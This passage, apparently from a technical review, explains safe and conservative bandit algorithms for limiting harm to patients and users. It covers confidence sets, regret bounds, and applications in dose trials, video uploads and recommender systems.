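The width of these bounds depends on the number of unknown parameters, not on the number of policies. Suppose the clinic chooses among three treatments and records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient. It then has 3¹⁰²⁴ deterministic policies, and dividing a 5% error level among them would require a margin of about 47 standard errors. Now suppose that the harm rate under each treatment is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each fact that is true of the patient. Each treatment then has eleven parameters, for 33 in total. In large samples, a joint 95% confidence set for these parameters gives every policy a margin of about 6.9 standard errors, which is about four times the 1.645 for a test of one policy.

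This is an example of a linear model. Such a model describes each combination of context and action by a list φ of d known numbers, called *features*, and assumes that the expected harm is φ · μ, where μ is a list of d unknown parameters. For a randomised policy, φ is the average of the features of the actions it might take. After n patients with features φᵢ and costs Cᵢ, the learner computes

M = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ and μ̂ = M⁻¹ Σᵢ Cᵢφᵢ.

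M records how much data the learner has in each direction, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the estimate μ̂ stable when data are scarce. The confidence set consists of all μ for which

√( (μ − μ̂)ᵀ M (μ − μ̂) ) ≤ β, with β = R · √( d · ln( (1 + nL²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ · S.

R measures the noise and is at most 1/2 for a yes-or-no outcome. L and S are the largest possible lengths of the feature and parameter vectors, and the learner must know all three in advance. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with many observations and wide in the others. The largest harm that any μ in the set gives to a policy with features φ is

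φ · μ̂ + w(φ), where w(φ) = β · √( φᵀ M⁻¹ φ ).

As with a confidence sequence, the probability that these ellipsoids all contain the true parameters, across every patient, is at least 1 − δ, so the learner does not need declining error levels.

The ellipsoid is convenient but conservative, even with a single parameter, when it is just an interval. Suppose that 10% of patients come to harm at 5 mg of the drug whose probability of harm is 0.02 per milligram. With λ = 1, a maximum dose of 20 mg and a maximum harm rate of 0.05 per milligram, the upper end of the interval after 100 patients is 0.058 per milligram. The highest certified dose is then 3.5 mg, which is below the 5 mg these patients took. An exact test of the same data would certify about 6 mg. The interval needs about 1,000 patients to certify 6 mg, because it allows for the largest possible noise and has to hold in every round.

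### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, turned these bounds into an algorithm called OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit). It starts from a known safe action with cost c₀ below the limit. In each round, it does the following:

1. Compute one confidence set for the reward parameters and another for the harm parameters.
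2. Keep only the policies whose upper bound on harm is at most τ.
3. Among these, use the policy with the highest upper bound on reward.

The third step makes the learner explore. A policy can have a high upper bound on reward because it is good or because the learner knows little about it. In the second case, using the policy provides the missing data. The second step keeps this exploration safe. Since the learner knows c₀, it estimates harm only in the remaining directions. The bound for the safe action is then exactly c₀, so at least one policy always qualifies.

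With a few treatments and no contexts, the calculation is a small linear program whose solution never mixes more than two treatments. Suppose the clinic knows that the standard treatment has a reward of 0.40 and a harm rate of 0.10 for type B patients. Its upper bounds on reward and harm are 0.62 and 0.22 for the low dose, and 0.75 and 0.30 for the high dose. Under a harm limit of 0.20, the clinic could give half of the patients the high dose and the rest the standard treatment, for an optimistic reward of 0.575. Giving five in six patients the low dose and the rest the standard treatment raises the optimistic reward slightly, to 0.583.

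OPLB's limit applies to the lottery over treatments, not to the treatment that a patient draws. It applies in every round, given that round's context, so it is stricter than a limit on the average over all patients. In 2024, Pacchiano and colleagues added LC-LUCB, a version for the still stricter limit on each chosen action. It uses the same bounds but needs actions that the learner can reach from the safe one in small steps.

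### Where the regret bound comes from

In an ordinary bandit, the best action is always available, so the learner's optimistic estimate for its own choice is at least as high as the best action's true reward. Here this argument can fail, because the second step may have excluded the best policy. Pacchiano and colleagues make the argument work again by using a wider confidence set for reward than for harm.

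Let r₀ be the safe action's reward, s = τ − c₀ its slack, and w the width of the harm bound for the best policy. The best policy's true harm is at most τ. Its estimate may be too high by w, and the upper bound adds another w, so the bound is at most τ + 2w. If this exceeds the limit, the learner can still use a lottery that follows the best policy with probability γ and takes the safe action otherwise. The largest γ that satisfies the limit is at least

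γ = s / (s + 2w).

With rewards between 0 and 1, this lottery earns at most (1 − γ)(1 − r₀) less than the best policy. Now multiply the width of the reward bound by a factor α. The lottery's optimistic reward then exceeds its true reward by at least γ(α − 1)w, which covers the loss if

γ(α − 1)w ≥ (1 − γ)(1 − r₀).

Since (1 − γ)/γ = 2w/s, the width w cancels, leaving α = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s. With this α, some permitted policy always has an optimistic reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward, and the learner chooses the permitted policy with the highest optimistic reward. Its regret in each round is therefore at most the gap between the optimistic and true rewards of the policy it chose, which is at most (α + 1)w(φₜ).

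The remaining step is to add up the widths. Each observation narrows the bound in its own direction, and there are only d directions. The sum of √(φₜᵀM⁻¹φₜ) over T rounds is therefore at most √(2Td · ln(1 + TL²/λ)). Multiplying by β, which is of order √d, gives

Regret(T) of order ( 1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) ) · d√T, up to logarithms.

Lotteries add a smaller term to the bound for the difference between a policy's average action and the action it draws. The 2020 version of the theorem had the simpler form d√T/(τ − c₀), and the 2024 version showed that a good safe action also lowers the bound. For K treatments without contexts, √(KT) replaces d√T. With several constraints, the smallest slack replaces τ − c₀.

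*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) gave a weaker bound for a related problem. Its algorithm explores at random among actions that are safe under any possible parameters before it starts to optimise. Its regret is of order √T if the best action is strictly within the safety limit and the learner knows by how much, but of order T^(2/3) if the best action is exactly at the limit. After a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The two papers' bounds are not directly comparable, because in the 2019 problem the learner never observes the constrained quantity and has to infer it from the loss it is minimising.

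### Why small slack makes learning slow

The slack limits how often the learner may try anything uncertain, and so how fast it can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the best policy's harm rate is exactly at the limit and its upper bound is 2w too high, where w = 1.22/√n after n patients have followed the policy. With slack s, the clinic can use the policy for a share s/(s + 2w) of its patients. This share is small at first, so the clinic is slow to collect the data that would raise it. Reaching a share of one half takes about 18/s² patients in total, two thirds of whom get the safe action. That is 1,800 patients with a slack of 0.10 and 180,000 with a slack of 0.01.

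No algorithm can avoid this delay entirely. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and a long enough run, some problem causes a regret of at least

max( d√T / (8e²), (1 − r₀) / (21(τ − c₀)²) ).

With r₀ = 0.40, the second term is 3 lost successes when the slack is 0.10 and 286 when it is 0.01. If the slack is as small as 1/√T (0.01 for 10,000 patients), worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared slack in this lower bound is the best possible.

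The upper bound is too loose to predict a clinic's actual regret. In an example with three treatments and no contexts, the standard treatment is the safe action, the limit is 0.20 and δ = 5%. After a million patients, the theorem for K treatments guarantees a regret of at most 0.72 successes per patient, whereas giving everyone the standard treatment would lose no more than 0.30. The factor α is 13 here, so the clinic learns little about the treatments from the optimistic rewards until it has an enormous amount of data.

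The published simulations only illustrate the theory. In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with four actions and averaged the results over ten runs. It stayed within the limit, and its regret grew as they lowered the limit towards the safe action's cost of zero. In 2024, they compared LC-LUCB with an earlier safe Thompson sampling method on small linear problems, also with ten runs each. LC-LUCB had lower regret on the first problem at all three limits they tried, and also on the second.

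If the clinic does not know the safe action's reward and cost, it can estimate them by using only that action at first. This adds regret of order ln(T/δ) times the larger of (1 − r₀)/s² and 1/(1 − r₀), so the delay is again long when the slack is small.

### Staying close to a baseline's reward

Conservative bandits use confidence sets to keep the reward itself from falling too far below a baseline's. Conservative Linear UCB, which Kazerouni and colleagues introduced, picks the action with the highest upper bound on reward. It takes that action only if the total reward since the start would still be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total under the worst parameters in the confidence set. Otherwise it follows the baseline for that round.

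Following the baseline builds up a budget for exploration. With a baseline reward of 0.40 and α = 0.10, nine patients on the standard treatment bring 3.6 expected successes, exactly what the constraint requires for ten patients. The learner can then try an unknown treatment on the tenth, even if it might never work. Once new treatments reliably do better than the baseline, they also add to the budget.

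Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns to the baseline only a finite number of times. Its regret is that of the ordinary linear algorithm, which is of order d√T up to logarithms, plus a constant that does not grow with T. In earlier work on conservative bandits without contexts, the extra regret from caution kept growing. But the constant can be huge. For the clinic's three treatments, the formula in the proof allows more than ten million rounds on the baseline.

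In simulations, the cautious phase was much shorter. Kazerouni and colleagues used 100 actions with four features each, took the tenth-best action as the baseline, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. In the first 1,000 rounds, the conservative algorithm never broke the constraint, while the ordinary one broke it in many rounds, especially when α was small. After the cautious phase, the conservative algorithm's regret per round approached that of the ordinary one. A second version of the conservative algorithm, for a baseline whose reward is unknown, has regret that grows at the same rate but with a different constant.

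Like any cumulative limit, this one lets good rounds offset later bad ones. The per-round threshold that Khezeli and Bitar set for the expected reward does not. Call the threshold b, and suppose that the known safe action has a reward of at least b₀, which is higher than b. To explore, their algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), plays

(1 − ρ) · safe action + ρ · random action.

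This is a physical blend, such as a combination of drug doses, rather than a random choice between actions. If no two actions differ in reward by more than D, a share ρ of at most (b₀ − b)/D keeps the blend above the threshold. Over time, SEGE replaces the original safe action with the one that has the highest lower bound on reward. It plays the action that currently looks best only if that action's lower bound is at least b and the data cover all directions well enough. This requires on the order of √T exploration rounds, and the expected regret is of order √T · log T.

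Khezeli and Bitar compared the two algorithms in 250 simulated runs with two-dimensional actions, a baseline reward of 2.24 and a threshold of 80% of that reward. SEGE stayed above the threshold in every run, but its regret initially grew faster than that of Conservative Linear UCB. Conservative Linear UCB fell below the threshold early on, which its constraint permits. SEGE can satisfy both algorithms' constraints if the error levels of all rounds add up to at most δ and the threshold is 1 − α times the baseline's reward.

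### Conservative bandits without a linear model

*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the cumulative constraint to nonlinear models such as neural networks. The learner minimises a loss, and its total loss must never exceed 1 + α times the baseline's total. This loss takes the place of the reward, so the constraint does not cover a separate harm.

Their method does without confidence sets, which are hard to construct for general functions. A prediction algorithm estimates the loss of each of the K actions, and the learner draws an action with probabilities that fall as the predicted loss rises:

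p(a) = 1 / ( K + g · (predicted loss of a − lowest predicted loss) ).

The action with the lowest predicted loss gets the remaining probability. With three treatments, g = 20 and predicted losses of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, the probabilities are 72%, 17% and 11%. Before using the drawn action, the learner adds up its predicted losses so far, the baseline's known losses and a safety margin. If the sum is too high, the learner follows the baseline instead.

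The margin depends on the prediction algorithm's own regret, meaning how much larger its total squared error is than that of the best function in the class. If that regret is at most P, the margin after m rounds of learning is

16 · √( m · (P + ln(4/δ)) ).

With P = 10, δ = 5% and m = 1,000, this margin is about 1,900, although the total loss in 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 1,000. The guarantee holds, but if the baseline has a loss of 0.60 per patient and α = 0.10, each baseline round adds 0.06 toward the margin, so a clinic would have to treat about 32,000 patients with the baseline before it could use the guarantee.

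With neural networks, Deb and colleagues obtain a regret of order √(KT log T) + K log(T)/α. The second term, the regret due to caution, now grows slowly with T instead of staying constant. A second algorithm replaces T in the main term with the best policy's total loss, which makes the bound smaller when that loss is small. Deb and colleagues report that both algorithms clearly outperformed the existing method on real-world data while satisfying the constraint.

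### General models of harm

Methods that limit a separate harm also extend beyond linear models. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the true reward and harm functions belong to known classes, and keep every function that fits the data well enough. A linear model needs d observations in different directions before it can predict everywhere. The *eluder dimension* generalizes this count to other classes. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each result can still surprise a learner who knows the approximate results of all the earlier actions.

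The resulting regret is of order

√( T · E_r · ln|G_r| ) + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) · √( T · E_c · ln|G_c| ),

leaving out smaller terms. G_r and G_c are the classes for reward and harm, |G| is the number of functions in a class and E is its eluder dimension. Only the harm term depends on the slack. The method limits each lottery's expected harm. It does not extend to a limit on each chosen action, because a small step from the safe action need no longer show what a larger step would do.

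The threshold for keeping a harm function includes a factor of 512. As a result, with 1,000 candidate functions and δ = 5%, the learner cannot exclude any of them in the first 7,000 rounds, however badly they fit.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) keeps the stricter requirement that every action be safe with high probability. Its method uses one existing algorithm to predict the unknown constraint and another to choose actions for reward, then converts those choices into safe ones. The regret depends on how well both algorithms perform, the eluder dimension of the constraint's class, and a new measure of how hard it is to learn safely. A lower bound shows that some dependence on this last measure is unavoidable in the long run, so for some classes safe learning is harder than ordinary learning even with the same number of observations. For linear constraints,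 the regret is of order √T.

### When each patient's own outcome must stay below the limit

The limit on realised cost that Dragazis and Pacchiano study calls for a second margin, for the variation between patients. In a simplified version of their dose model, suppose that a patient's toxicity is the dose times a number that varies normally around 0.02 per milligram, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The clinic wants toxicity to stay at or below 0.20 with probability 95%. If it knew these numbers, the highest dose would be

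0.20 / (0.02 + 1.645 · 0.01) = 5.5 mg,

compared with 10 mg under a limit on expected toxicity.

A clinic that does not know the mean can replace 0.02 with the upper end of its confidence set. If that is 0.033, the highest dose is 4.0 mg. A patient's probability of exceeding the limit is then at most 5% plus the probability that the confidence set misses the true mean. More data shrink the margin for uncertainty about the mean but not the margin for variation between patients, so the dose rises towards 5.5 mg but not beyond it. The clinic also needs a trustworthy bound on the variation between patients, because a few very sensitive patients can break this guarantee even if they would not break a limit on the average.

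### Accepting some violations

A learner without a known safe action can be optimistic about harm as well as reward, treating each action as safe until the data show otherwise. It permits every action whose *lower* bound on harm is at most τ and chooses the one with the highest upper bound on reward.

This makes the regret proof much shorter. As long as the confidence sets are valid, the best safe action always remains available, so the reward set needs no extra width. In each round, both the reward lost and the amount by which harm exceeds the limit are at most 2w(φₜ). Adding up the widths as before gives

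Regret(T) and total violation(T), each of order d√T up to logarithms.

Neither bound depends on the slack, but patients bear the risk that the slack would otherwise absorb. With a margin of 1.22/√n, a treatment that harms 60% of patients typically remains available until about 10 patients have received it, and one that harms 24% until about 930 have. If the limit is 20%, these treatments cause about 4 and 37 more harms than the limit allows. Actions just above the limit therefore contribute most to the total violation, because the learner takes longer to recognise them, although clearly dangerous actions put each patient who receives them at greater risk.

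This process ends early if there are only a few separate actions, each with a harm rate clearly above or below the limit. The doubly optimistic algorithms in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* keep the number of unsafe choices logarithmic in this way. When actions can vary continuously, some may lie arbitrarily close to the limit.

Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama proved in 2024 that this difficulty is unavoidable. Any algorithm must have regret or total violation of order √T on some linear problems that look easy because every inferior corner of the set of safe actions has a clearly lower reward. For example, suppose a drug's harm is either 0.0200 or 0.0202 per milligram, and its reward is proportional to dose, reaching 0.70 at 10 mg. Under a harm limit of 0.20, the best dose is 10 mg in the first case and 9.90 mg in the second. After 10,000 patients,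 the two cases differ by only half a standard error, so the clinic can't tell them apart. If it gives everyone 9.95 mg, it loses about 35 successes in the first case and causes about 10 expected harms above the limit in the second. Changing the dose can reduce one of these numbers only by raising the other. With 100 times as many patients and a difference one tenth as large, both numbers are ten times as high.

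A learner can choose whether regret or safety violations grow at order √T. With a known safe action, optimistic-pessimistic methods avoid violations with high probability, and their regret is of order √T. On problems whose safe set has flat sides, the doubly optimistic algorithm of Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama has regret that grows only like log² T, but its violations are of order √T. If the clinic tolerates a fixed small excess over the limit, the violations beyond that tolerance also grow only like log² T.

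Finding the best action under all parameters in two confidence sets can be slow. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* instead adds random noise to the estimates and solves an ordinary linear program with the result. Its bounds are larger by a factor of about √d. Gangrade and Saligrama give one version that uses a known safe action and avoids violations, and another that needs no safe action and limits the total violation.

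### Splitting or confidence sets?

| | Sample splitting | Confidence sets |
|---|---|---|
| Model of harm | None, if the clinic knows the propensities | A class that contains the true harm function, such as linear functions |
| Knowledge at the start | A safe baseline, with slack if the learner collects its own data | A safe action with slack, and bounds on the noise and the parameters; doubly optimistic methods need no safe action |
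| Guarantee | An error level for each test, usually for average harm over patients | One error level for all policies and rounds, usually for harm in each context; doubly optimistic methods limit total violation instead |
| Data use | Each patient helps either to propose or to test | Each patient does both, but margins grow with the number of parameters |
| Computation | Any search method, then one test | An optimisation in every round: a small linear program for a few treatments, but possibly intractable for linear models with contexts |

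Using every patient's data twice does not in itself produce narrower bounds. In large samples, a split that tests one candidate on 80% of the data has a margin of 1.84 standard errors of a whole-sample estimate. In the same units, a joint 95% confidence set has a margin of 1.96 with one parameter, 3.5 with six and 6.9 with 33. Confidence sets save data because the model allows data on one action to be used to estimate the effects of others. Data from patients on 5 mg can show that 6 mg is safe before anyone has taken it, whereas a split needs patients who received the dose being tested.

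Confidence sets are therefore preferable when the limit has to hold for every patient from the first round, actions can change in small steps, and a model with few parameters is credible. Dose finding for a well-understood drug may meet these conditions. A split is usually better for a finished trial with known propensities and a limit that has to hold only on average, especially if the clinic wants to search a large or complicated class of policies. It is also better when nobody trusts the model of harm.

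A clinic can combine a confidence set with an independent test when it introduces a new dose gradually. It uses the confidence set to choose a dose that is safe enough to try on a small group, then checks the harms in that group before giving the dose to everyone else. The clinic can then decide whether to adopt the dose without relying on the model, although the safety of the first patients still depends on it.

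## How have safe bandits fared in medicine and online services?

There is little evidence from practice. Daulton and colleagues tried their algorithm on live video uploads at Facebook in 2019, but four more recent applied studies replayed old records or used simulations. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) replayed a drug trial. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) developed a method with clinical trials in mind but tested it on other data. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) simulated a service that has to introduce new items. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) studied experiments with a control group.

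| Study | Safety requirement | Data | What was proved | How violations were counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanrar and colleagues | No limit; safety is part of the objective | Simulations, replayed trial | Large-sample confidence sequences for efficacy | Not counted |
| Avery and colleagues | Each outcome close to that under the standard treatment, or better | Film ratings, chemical simulator, synthetic data | A limit on the share of steps with a violation | Per step, as a share of all steps |
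| Daulton and colleagues | Each upload nearly as likely to succeed as before | Simulations, live tests | Nothing | Per action in simulations, average reliability in live tests |
| Kiyohara and colleagues | Average reward at least 95% of the existing policy's | Simulations based on film ratings and document labels | Existence of a solution that passes the estimated constraint | Per learned policy, by its average reward |
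| Das and colleagues | Each user's expected reward close to the baseline's, or better | Synthetic data | A bound on the expected number of violations | Per user and round |

### Weighing harm against benefit in a dose trial

A dose-finding trial compares several doses of a new drug to choose one for a larger trial. Most such trials assign the doses with equal probability, so many participants get a dose that works poorly or harms them. The algorithm of Kanrar and colleagues, Risk-inclusive Thompson Sampling (RiTS), moves later participants towards better doses. It fits one model of efficacy and one of safety, with higher scores being better in both. For each new participant, it draws many random versions of the two models that fit the data so far. In each draw, the winning dose is the one with the highest value of

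w · efficacy + (1 − w) · safety.

RiTS then assigns each dose with a probability equal to its share of wins. The weight w determines how much benefit can make up for harm. Kanrar and colleagues suggest a high weight in cancer trials, where patients may accept more toxicity, and a low one for skin diseases. But a sufficiently effective dose can win however harmful it is, so the weight is not a safety constraint.

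Kanrar and co-authors, two of whom work at Pfizer, replayed a trial of a drug for alopecia areata, an autoimmune disease that causes hair loss. The trial had randomly assigned 654 participants to a placebo or one of five doses. Efficacy was the change in hair loss after 24 weeks, and safety was the change in the number of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The last column of the table combines the two average scores with w = 0.5.

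| Arm | Efficacy | Safety | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | −0.52 | 0.46 | −0.030 |
| Dose 1 (lowest) | −0.63 | 0.13 | −0.250 |
| Dose 2 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.035 |
| Dose 3 | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.100 |
| Dose 4 | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.075 |
| Dose 5 (highest) | 0.44 | −0.30 | 0.070 |

Dose 3 has the highest combined score and is also the dose that was approved. But on these averages, it scores highest only if the weight w is between about 0.41 and 0.59. The placebo scores highest below that range, and the highest dose does above it. A limit requiring an average safety score of at least −0.15 would instead rule out the highest dose however well it worked, leaving dose 3 as the most effective option.

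In 1,000 replays, ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores safety, favoured the highest dose. RiTS gave that dose to fewer participants and slightly favoured doses 3 and 4. Early in the trial, RiTS also identified the highest dose as the most effective more often than ordinary Thompson sampling did, but less often than equal randomisation.

Whenever an algorithm chose a dose that the participant had not received, a model predicted the outcome. With six arms, equal randomisation matches the real assignment one time in six, so five sixths of the outcomes under equal randomisation were predictions. Such a replay shows which doses an algorithm would choose, but it can't reveal harms that the model fails to predict.

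The only proof for RiTS concerns efficacy. RiTS estimates each dose's benefit over the placebo with a doubly robust estimator and puts a confidence sequence around the estimate. The sequence is valid in large samples even if the outcome model is wrong. A trial could use it to stop early once a dose clearly works, but Kanrar and colleagues did not test a similar rule for stopping because of harm.

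In simulated trials with 200 participants and four arms, the confidence sequence reliably kept its nominal error rate only if every participant had at least a 10% chance of being assigned to each arm, however bad that arm looked. If a trial with this minimum randomises the first 24 participants equally, even the worst-looking arm gets about 24 participants on average.

### Comparing with a treatment the patient did not get

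RiTS compares average safety across doses. A clinic may instead want to know whether a patient is worse off on the new drug than on the standard one.

Avery and colleagues predict the missing outcome, the one the patient would have had on the standard drug. Their method builds on safe Bayesian optimisation, which models outcomes as a smooth random function and tries only options that the model considers safe. A treatment is safe for a patient if the outcome is at most a tolerance ω worse than it would have been under the standard treatment. The method splits past records of the standard treatment into two parts and uses them as follows:

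1. Train a model on the first part to predict a patient's outcome under the standard treatment.
2. Use the second part to find the 99th percentile of the amount by which actual outcomes exceed predictions.
3. Add this amount to the prediction for each new patient. The result is an upper bound that is too low for about 1% of patients.
4. Compare the patient's outcome on the new treatment with this bound. If it is worse by more than ω, record a violation and choose later treatments more cautiously.

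The method uses a lower target for the rate of recorded violations to allow for those that the bound misses. If the permitted rate is 10%, the target is (0.10 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 9.1%. The proof assumes that the past records represent the new patients, after reweighting if necessary.

This comparison can be very strict when patients vary a lot. Suppose the standard drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average, but the effect varies unpredictably between patients with a standard deviation of 8. The upper bound is then 28.6 points. With a tolerance of 5, the new drug has to lower a patient's blood pressure by at least 23.6 points. A drug as good as the standard would do so in fewer than 5% of patients, and the method would record a violation for the rest. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that wide bounds or a low tolerance can make their method return to the standard treatment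 too often.

The risk from new treatments can also be higher than the guaranteed rate, because patients on the standard treatment count in the total but never as violations. If 80 of 100 patients get the standard treatment, a 10% limit allows violations in half of the 20 who get a new one.

Avery and colleagues ran their experiments with a 10% limit and ten random seeds each. In one, a recommender had to suggest less popular films without lowering ratings too much, and another used a simulator of a chemical reaction. The method stayed within the limit, and only a few of the violations it recorded were real. An optimiser without a safety constraint far exceeded the limit. In synthetic data, the guarantee failed when the population changed and the method did not adjust its weights. For gradual change, they propose giving the standard treatment in every second step to keep the records current.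 They also caution that limiting the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

A control group provides current data on the standard treatment. Das and colleagues describe farmers testing new fertilisers or seeds over several seasons. If each site records the difference in yield between a treated plot and a control plot, a good season that raises both yields equally does not change that difference. Their algorithm, Dri-MED, relies on this and assumes that changing conditions affect the noise but not the average effect of an action. A fertiliser that works only in wet years would break this assumption.

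Dri-MED is designed to keep each user's expected reward in every round at or above a fixed share of the baseline's. It lowers an action's probability if the action looks worse than the best one, and lowers it further if it might break the constraint. Das and colleagues prove that the expected number of violations is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of unknown parameters. Violations must therefore become rare in a long experiment. However, the bound does not limit how severe each violation is, and early users have little protection because Dri-MED chooses an action that has too little data with probability one half, whether or not it looks safe.

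In simulations with 10 users, five actions and 1,000 rounds, Dri-MED's violation rate quickly fell to zero after an initial exploration phase. Four standard bandit algorithms kept violating the constraint, but none was designed to respect it, so the experiment does not show how Dri-MED compares with other safe methods.

### Live tests on video uploads

The Facebook service handled millions of uploads a day. For each one, Daulton and colleagues' algorithm received 39 numbers describing the device, connection and video, and chose one of four quality levels from 360p to 1080p. The upload's chance of success had to be at least 1 − α times its chance under the existing policy.

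Daulton and colleagues did not know in advance which α would work best or how much reward to give for each quality level, so they tuned these settings together, trying α between 0 and 0.06. They compared each combination with the existing policy in a randomised A/B test. They aimed to upload more 1080p videos at full quality without reducing the overall share of successful uploads.

Every version without the safety constraint made uploads less reliable. With the constraint, many versions improved both quality and reliability, and reliability did not fall when α was close to zero. But the search for a good limit included settings that made uploads less reliable for some users.

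These results are averages, although the constraint applied to each upload. An upload succeeds or fails only once, so its probability of success can't be observed. Daulton and colleagues could have compared reliability within groups, such as users with slow connections, but they do not report such a comparison. The live results therefore don't show whether the per-upload constraint protected the users it was meant for.

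Even a small α can allow the failure rate to more than double. If the existing policy succeeds 95% of the time, α = 0.06 permits a success rate as low as 89.3%, so the failure rate could rise from 5% to 10.7%.

### Recommending items without data

A music service regularly adds songs that its existing policy has never recommended. Recommending them can keep users interested, but the service has no data on how users will respond. Kiyohara and colleagues require a new policy to earn at least 95% of the existing policy's average reward.

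Their first method, Safe OPG, trains a policy on one half of the logged data. It uses the other half to compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's reward, much as HCPI does. If the bound is too low, training moves the policy closer to past choices that earned a reward.

The algorithm splits the data in two, but it uses the second half after each of 10,000 training steps to set its level of caution. The final policy therefore depends on its own test data, so the guarantee from sample splitting does not apply. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that some solution satisfies the estimated constraint, but this does not bound the probability that the true reward is too low. Keeping a third part of the data for a single final test would solve the problem.

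In simulations based on film ratings, Safe OPG rarely recommended new items, because its bound counts no reward from them. A second method, DEPSUE, deploys several policies in turn and applies the safety limit to their cumulative reward, so later policies can earn less if earlier ones earned more than required. For example, if the limit is 95% of the existing policy's reward and the first four policies each earn 105%, the fifth may earn as little as 55%, because the average over all five would still be 95%.

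Kiyohara and colleagues also tested the methods on a dataset of labelled documents, treating 8,000 labels as existing items and 2,000 as new ones. They ran each method 30 times with simulated rewards. The table shows rewards relative to the existing policy and the share of recommendations that went to new items.

| Method | Reward, poor existing policy | New items | Reward, near-optimal existing policy | New items |
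|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety test | 0.837 | 16.7% | 0.563 | 13.1% |
| Random new item 5% of the time | 0.992 | 5.0% | 0.978 | 5.0% |
| Safe OPG | 1.094 | 9.1% | 1.038 | 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 1.032 | 10.8% | 0.968 | 2.4% |

The method without a safety test broke the constraint in every run. DEPSUE broke it in two of the 30 runs with a near-optimal existing policy, although Kiyohara and colleagues write that it satisfied the constraint perfectly. The other two methods never broke it.

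The method in the second row follows the existing policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new item at random. Because rewards can't be negative, it always keeps at least 95% of the existing reward, without any data or confidence bound. When the existing policy was near-optimal, this method recommended more new items than DEPSUE and earned more reward. DEPSUE did better on both counts when the existing policy was poor.

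Checking policies on separate data did not reliably catch the unsafe ones. Kiyohara and colleagues used 50,000 further records from the film simulation to estimate whether policies trained without a safety test were better than the existing one. With a reward model alone, every unsafe policy passed. With the doubly robust estimator, 72% of the unsafe policies from one training method passed, as did 47% from another. With inverse-propensity weights, the figures were 10% and 32%. For new items, the doubly robust estimator has no records to correct the reward model's predictions, so it relies entirely on the model. The checks also allowed no margin for sampling error.

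### Delayed and rare harms

The result of an upload is known soon, but the alopecia trial measured outcomes after 24 weeks. Kanrar and colleagues assumed in their simulations that each participant's outcome would be known after ten more people had joined. A trial of 654 people with a 24-week outcome would have to recruit for about 30 years to match that assumption. If it recruited everyone within 24 weeks, RiTS would have no outcomes to learn from and would simply randomise. Kanrar and colleagues suggest using results from earlier follow-up visits, which would help only if they predict the later outcome. They also warn that staff can infer from a run of assignments to one arm which treatment seems to be working.

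Rare harms are even harder to handle. RiTS works with continuous measurements such as cell counts, but Kanrar and colleagues leave yes-or-no events to future work. Better models would not help with a side effect so rare that it probably won't occur during the trial.

The method of Avery and colleagues also needs more data when the permitted violation rate is low. Without reweighting, a 99% upper bound requires at least 99 past patients in the second part of the records. Their blood pressure example permits violations in only 1% of steps, so the bound must be wrong less than 1% of the time. If it may be wrong only 0.1% of the time, it needs at least 999 patients. Several comparisons make this harder. With a permitted rate of 5% and four estimated outcomes that may each be wrong 1% of the time, the method can allow recorded violations in only about 1% of steps.
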